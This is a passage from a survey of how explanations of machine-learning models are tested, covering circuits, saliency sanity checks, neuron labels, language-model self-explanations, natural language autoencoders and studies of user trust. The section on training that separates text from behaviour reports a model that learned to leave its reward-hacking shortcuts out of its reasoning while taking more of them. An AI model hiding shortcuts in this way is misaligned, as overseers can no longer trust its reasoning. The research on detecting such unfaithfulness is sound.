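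### Two ways to fit the same evidence

Evidence underspecifies an explanation when it contains too few different cases to rule out the alternatives. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always rise and fall together. The model answers "yes" when $x_2$ is at least zero, but an explanation that attributes the answer to $x_1$ still predicts every answer in the data. If the inputs later vary independently, and each is positive half the time, that explanation will be right only half the time.

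The two salary figures on the lender's form have the same relationship. Lakkaraju and colleagues would look for an explanation $E$ that still matches the model $B$ after the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(E(x + \delta),\, B(x + \delta)\big)\Big].$$

This method applies adversarial training to an explanation. On data from health care, criminal justice and education, the resulting explanations matched the model better than those of LIME and SHAP when the population changed, and at least as well on the original data. For the salary figures, however, $\Delta$ would have to include impossible applications.

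How the data is represented can have a similar effect. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that changing the measure of distance between data points can alter a classifier's explanations even when its performance stays similar. It recommends that researchers state which measure they used.

Overdetermination is a property of the network itself. It occurs when several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, which can be put in terms of cats. Let $X$ be 1 if a picture shows pointed ears and 0 otherwise. Two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the network answers "cat" if at least one of them is on.

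A researcher looks for a circuit by keeping some units and setting the rest to zero. Keeping only $A$ reproduces every answer, and so does keeping only $B$ or both. Switching off either unit in the full network changes nothing, which might suggest that neither matters. To separate the explanations, the researcher can show a picture without pointed ears and force one unit on:

| | Matches ordinary answers | Answer with $A$ forced on | Answer with $B$ forced on |
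|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | – | cat | cat |
| Circuit $\{A\}$ | yes | cat | not cat |
| Circuit $\{B\}$ | yes | not cat | cat |
| Circuit $\{A, B\}$ | yes | cat | cat |

Only the circuit with both units passes every test. Preferring the smallest circuit would have ruled it out at the start, without giving any reason to choose between $A$ and $B$.

The paper generalises from this example by defining an interpretability task as a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest average error. When at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, and permitting more kinds of explanation can only increase it. The interventions to add are obvious in the two-unit network, but in a large network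 backup mechanisms may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

### Comparison with randomised networks

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the new heat maps with the originals. For the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do. A program that outlines the edges in a photograph would fail the test because its output doesn't depend on the weights.

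According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, were insensitive to the weights even though they had done well on other measures. A second version of the test compares the network with one trained on shuffled labels.

The results depend on how the tester sets up the comparison. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the tester chooses the random weights. A failure on one set of pictures may therefore be due as much to the pictures as to the method.

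Passing the weight-randomisation test proves less than researchers sometimes claim. The test can expose a method that ignores the network, but it can't confirm that a method describes the network correctly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But if a program used the weights only as the starting number for a random pattern of dots, its maps would also change completely with the weights, and they would reveal nothing about the decision.

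*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical version for all kinds of explanation. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and records how well each explanation fits. If $r$ of the copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a modest number of copies can meet the 5% standard.

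The paper tested this with 100 randomised copies of BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted a review's tone much better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the copies. Another experiment used a different model's activations for place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The model's initial representations of the words explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% by the last randomised layer, while the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the randomised ones.

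These comparisons separate what the trained layers add from what was already in the words. They do not show whether the model uses that information, or which of several rival explanations of a trained network to prefer. In the two-unit example, circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ could both easily beat every randomised copy.

### Guarantees for neuron labels

Similar questions arise when researchers label a single neuron with a concept such as "signage". In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because researchers search for a human concept that matches a neuron instead of training a network to match a human concept. They can therefore use standard results about how well a finite sample represents all the data.

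Suppose that the similarity between a neuron and a concept is the share of images on which they agree about "on" or "off". With $n$ independently sampled images and a list of $|C|$ concepts, the measured similarity of every concept is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.023. The concept that scores best on the sample is then at most 0.046 worse than the best one on the list.

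The guarantee is only as useful as the measure of similarity. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a neuron is on for 5% of images and a rare concept is present in 0.1%. The two agree on 95.1% of images, mostly because the neuron is usually off and the concept is usually absent. But only 1.8% of the images that switch the neuron on contain the concept. In their tests, agreement needs the fewest images to estimate reliably, but here even a very precise estimate would support a poor label. Measures that focus on the images where the neuron is on avoid this problem, but they need more data because there are few such images.

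To measure stability, Yan and colleagues resample the same collection of images with replacement 100 times and label the neuron each time. They report the set of concepts that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. They test NetDissect, which compares neurons with marked regions in pictures, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text. The table shows the average share of runs that returned a neuron's most common label.

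| Network | CLIP-Dissect | NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

Covering 90% of the runs took an average of seven NetDissect labels on ConvNeXt-Base, compared with 1.3 on ViT-B/16. A single label for a ConvNeXt neuron would hide most of that uncertainty.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the reported set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds that of every other concept by a fixed amount, so it doesn't cover the case in which two concepts fit equally well.

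The proof also assumes the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images. Yan and colleagues describe a neuron in a chest X-ray network that seems to detect cloudy lungs but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If cloudy lungs and those markings almost always appear together in the collection, all 100 runs could label the neuron "cloudy lungs". The procedure is a good way to measure how much a label depends on the choice of images from one collection, but agreement between runs cannot rule out a bias throughout that collection.

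### Whether usefulness is enough

A pragmatist can reply that nobody needs a single correct explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees. It treats explanations as simplified models for answering particular questions, which people are free to choose. Once they have chosen the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, it is a matter of fact which explanation does best. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm can accept this too, since they also need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

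The reply works well for explanations that can all be true together, such as the counterfactuals for the refused applicant, but less well when explanations lead to different actions. Circuit $\{A\}$ is useful to an engineer who wants a smaller network, because deleting $B$ changes none of the ordinary answers. An engineer who wants the network to ignore pointed ears might use the same circuit and delete $A$, but the network would still answer "cat" because of $B$. So an explanation that is useful for one purpose still needs a separate test for another.

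An explanation can be useful without being correct, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of meaningless highlighting that helped users. The paper on dead salmons therefore recommends that tests of usefulness also include randomised networks and estimates of uncertainty.

Whoever chooses the task can still pick one that favours the explanation they prefer. The paper acknowledges this and asks researchers to disclose their choices. The lender in Hinns and colleagues' example disclosed a rule only after seeing which explanation the rule would select, so disclosure helps most when it comes before the results.

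When several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the two-unit network, before anyone forces a unit on, that takes one sentence: either unit is enough to reproduce the answers, and the evidence does not show which unit or units the network uses. For a large network, the full list could be far too long to read.

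## Explanations of language models in words

A full list of rival circuits may be too long to read, but a language model can explain its answer in a few sentences of plain English. Such an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately describe how the model produced the answer.

### Three kinds of text

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text explanations, which justify an answer, from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before it answers. Researchers can also train a separate system to describe a model's internal activations in words. Suppose that a language model reads a patient's record and answers that the patient has heart disease:

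| Text | Example | What it would have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | "I said yes mainly because of the patient's age." | How the answer depends on the record. A different age should affect it as much as the text implies. |
| Written reasoning | "The patient is 62. Risk rises with age, so..." | The steps that produced the answer. Altering a step should alter what follows from it. |
| Description of an activation | "An older patient; leaning towards a diagnosis" | What the activation represents and what it does. Changing it should have the effect described. |

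A language model's written reasoning can help cause its answer, because the model processes all the text so far each time it adds a word. But the model may also reach the answer by another route. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the model often gave the same answer. This does not prove that the model ignored the intact reasoning, since it may have had two routes that were each sufficient, like the two-unit network that recognises pointed ears.

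In other experiments, a misleading hint in the question changed the model's answer, but its reasoning never mentioned the hint. This is stronger evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. However, the test only works on models that fall for the hint, and newer models do so less often.

### Predicting a model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a different test. Under this test, a self-explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

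The test starts with a model that answers a question about, say, a patient and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar patient from the same dataset, whose record differs in one or two features. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts what the first model will say about the new patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

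$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the NSG is 30%. A value of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The topics included heart disease, diabetes, income, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They averaged the results over five predictor models. Earlier tests had often inserted random words or used artificial edits, some of which produced medically inconsistent patients; using real records avoids that problem.

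Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The gain varied widely by topic, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently cannot be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking each question many times. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8%, but the measured value was 35.6%. For the largest Gemma model, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall for both models therefore had other causes.

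The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if every predictor that reads it makes the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 13% for the smallest Gemma model, compared with about 6–9% for the larger models they list. In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

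In the income dataset, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not. This result does not support the idea that models hide social biases. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts.

### What successful prediction leaves open

An explanation can pass this test on familiar questions and fail on unfamiliar ones. If the lender's model used only the annual salary but explained its decisions by the monthly one, an observer who believed the explanation could still predict the decision on every form where the two figures agree. Test questions drawn from real records are realistic, but they never include the mismatched form that would expose the error.

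Asking more distant questions does not fully solve the problem. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. An observer then has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer would not need to include.

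An explanation can also predict a model's behaviour without describing its cause. In the extreme case, an explanation that listed the model's answers to all the nearby questions would achieve an NSG of 100% without giving any reasons. Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to achieve a high NSG, but such training might reward explanations that predict behaviour well, even if they give the wrong reasons for it.

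Mayne and colleagues partly addressed this problem by replacing each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in another family that gave the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
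| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was small. Another model's explanation, written without access to the first model's internals, provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the predictive value evidently does not require a model to observe its own computation. The other model's explanation could still be correct, since the two models may have reached the same answer for the same reasons.

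Conversely, a faithful explanation can score zero. If the predictor has already predicted that age decided the diagnosis, a truthful explanation to that effect adds nothing. The NSG therefore measures how much useful information explanations add on average, so a good result for a model does not guarantee that any particular explanation is right.

Even so, the test can expose explanations that don't fit the model's behaviour, as it did with GPT-5.2's principle. Applicants and doctors also often want to know how the answer would change if the facts were slightly different. The test addresses that question directly, while SHAP values can't reliably be used to answer it.

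### Training that separates text from behaviour

The models in this test had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, but training can create one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a solution that earns a high grade without properly doing the task. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

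This probably happens because a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If shortcuts still earn high grades, the model gets more reward by leaving them out of the text than by giving them up.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the behaviour had become much rarer.

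This was one small run, separate from the training of any released model, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But in a comparable run at Google without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

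Mayne and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning, like its self-explanations, helped to predict its answers. Further training could weaken that connection while leaving the text just as fluent, so developers would need to repeat any test of faithfulness afterwards.

### Turning activations into English

A model's activations might show what it is doing more directly than the text it writes for users. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and co-workers at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into English and back. It uses an English description in place of a sparse autoencoder's list of features, so nobody has to label features afterwards.

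The method has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation $h$ where the model would normally receive a word, and writes a description of four or five short fragments. The reconstructor, which contains only the model's earlier layers, reads the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of $h$. Training adjusts both parts to make $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ small. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward when $\hat h$ is closer to $h$.

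Researchers measure the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the system does no better than always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the FVE was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two parts could achieve a low error by developing a code that only they can use. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and co-workers first trained the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. The fluent English therefore comes mainly from these two additions rather than from reconstruction.

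### Identifying without explaining

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Their example is a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

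They therefore demand a check that could refute the explanation. Their model is an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model's internal features suggested that it first identified the state as Texas and then answered "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should have had no such effect, and the explanation would have failed. (The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the answer came from the model itself.)

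Fraser-Taliente and co-workers' own measurements partly support the criticism. The team deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, so the score partly reflects whether claims are true. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, so the score also gives some credit to false claims that are close to the subject. The results were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The experiment did not cover claims about the model's thinking, which Šekrst and Geld consider the most doubtful.

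*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a clearer failure in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the ground truth for every activation. Verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. This shows that the training objective permits such codes, but it doesn't show that they are common in practice. Fraser-Taliente and co-workers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and found little evidence of them.

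Other researchers have tested the descriptions against independently known facts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages to check whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal the writer's native language. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had a verbaliser describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. These tests can refute a description, because it may name the wrong language or word. They are good tests of what an activation contains, but they do not show how the model uses it.

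The reconstructor can help with that second question. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, a description at the end of the first line indicated that it planned to end the next one with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and co-workers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed both versions and added the difference between the reconstructions to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld point out that the evidence comes from the change in behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They recommend the same procedure for other claims. If editing a claim does not change the reconstruction, the score does not support that claim. If the edit does change the reconstruction, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

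In another experiment, changing a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalised" changed the model's choices. This shows that the activation influences the choice, but not whether the activation represents a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give certain answers.

Fraser-Taliente and co-workers also advise readers to treat the descriptions as hypotheses, look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld call this advice "sound exactly where it is least needed", because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden aims. Their criticism goes slightly too far, because experiments can rule out some alternatives to a description without such a record, even though they cannot prove the description right. Suppose a description indicates that the model believes someone is testing it. The activation might instead track whether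 a prompt looks artificial, and the experiments so far would have given the same results in either case. Researchers could use prompts that look artificial but are plainly not tests, and see which account predicts the activation better.

Psychologists face a similar problem with people. In a 2005 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped some of the pictures and asked participants to explain their choices. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choices.

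### Better judgement or more confidence

Explanations in words might still help people decide when to trust a model, even if the explanations are unfaithful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but usually could not solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

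Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw some form of explanation. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the published figures for the other two columns.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
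| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while the full reasoning and the one-sided arguments merely persuaded them. The table supports this only in part. People who saw a one-sided argument did accept more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation. But the full reasoning led to exactly as many correct judgements as the arguments for and against. It mainly made people accept more right answers, while the arguments for and against also made them reject more wrong ones. That difference matters if accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

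Each group also made only about 200 judgements, so chance alone could easily have produced the largest difference in accuracy, 6.6 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that none of the explanations made people good at this task, since even the best groups misjudged about four answers in ten.

These participants could not check the answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people the documents behind a model's verdicts on factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, while others saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. All participants could use the verdict or decide to do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

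People rated the explanations as helpful, but the explanations had no measurable effect on how often people used the verdicts, how confident they were in their own decisions or how much they trusted the system. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, but these differences could be due to chance.

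The explanations did change how many documents people opened. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those with one. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, or a single document, was often enough for a decision. Reading less evidence did not measurably harm decisions in this experiment, but it leaves people more dependent on the explanation when the explanation is wrong.
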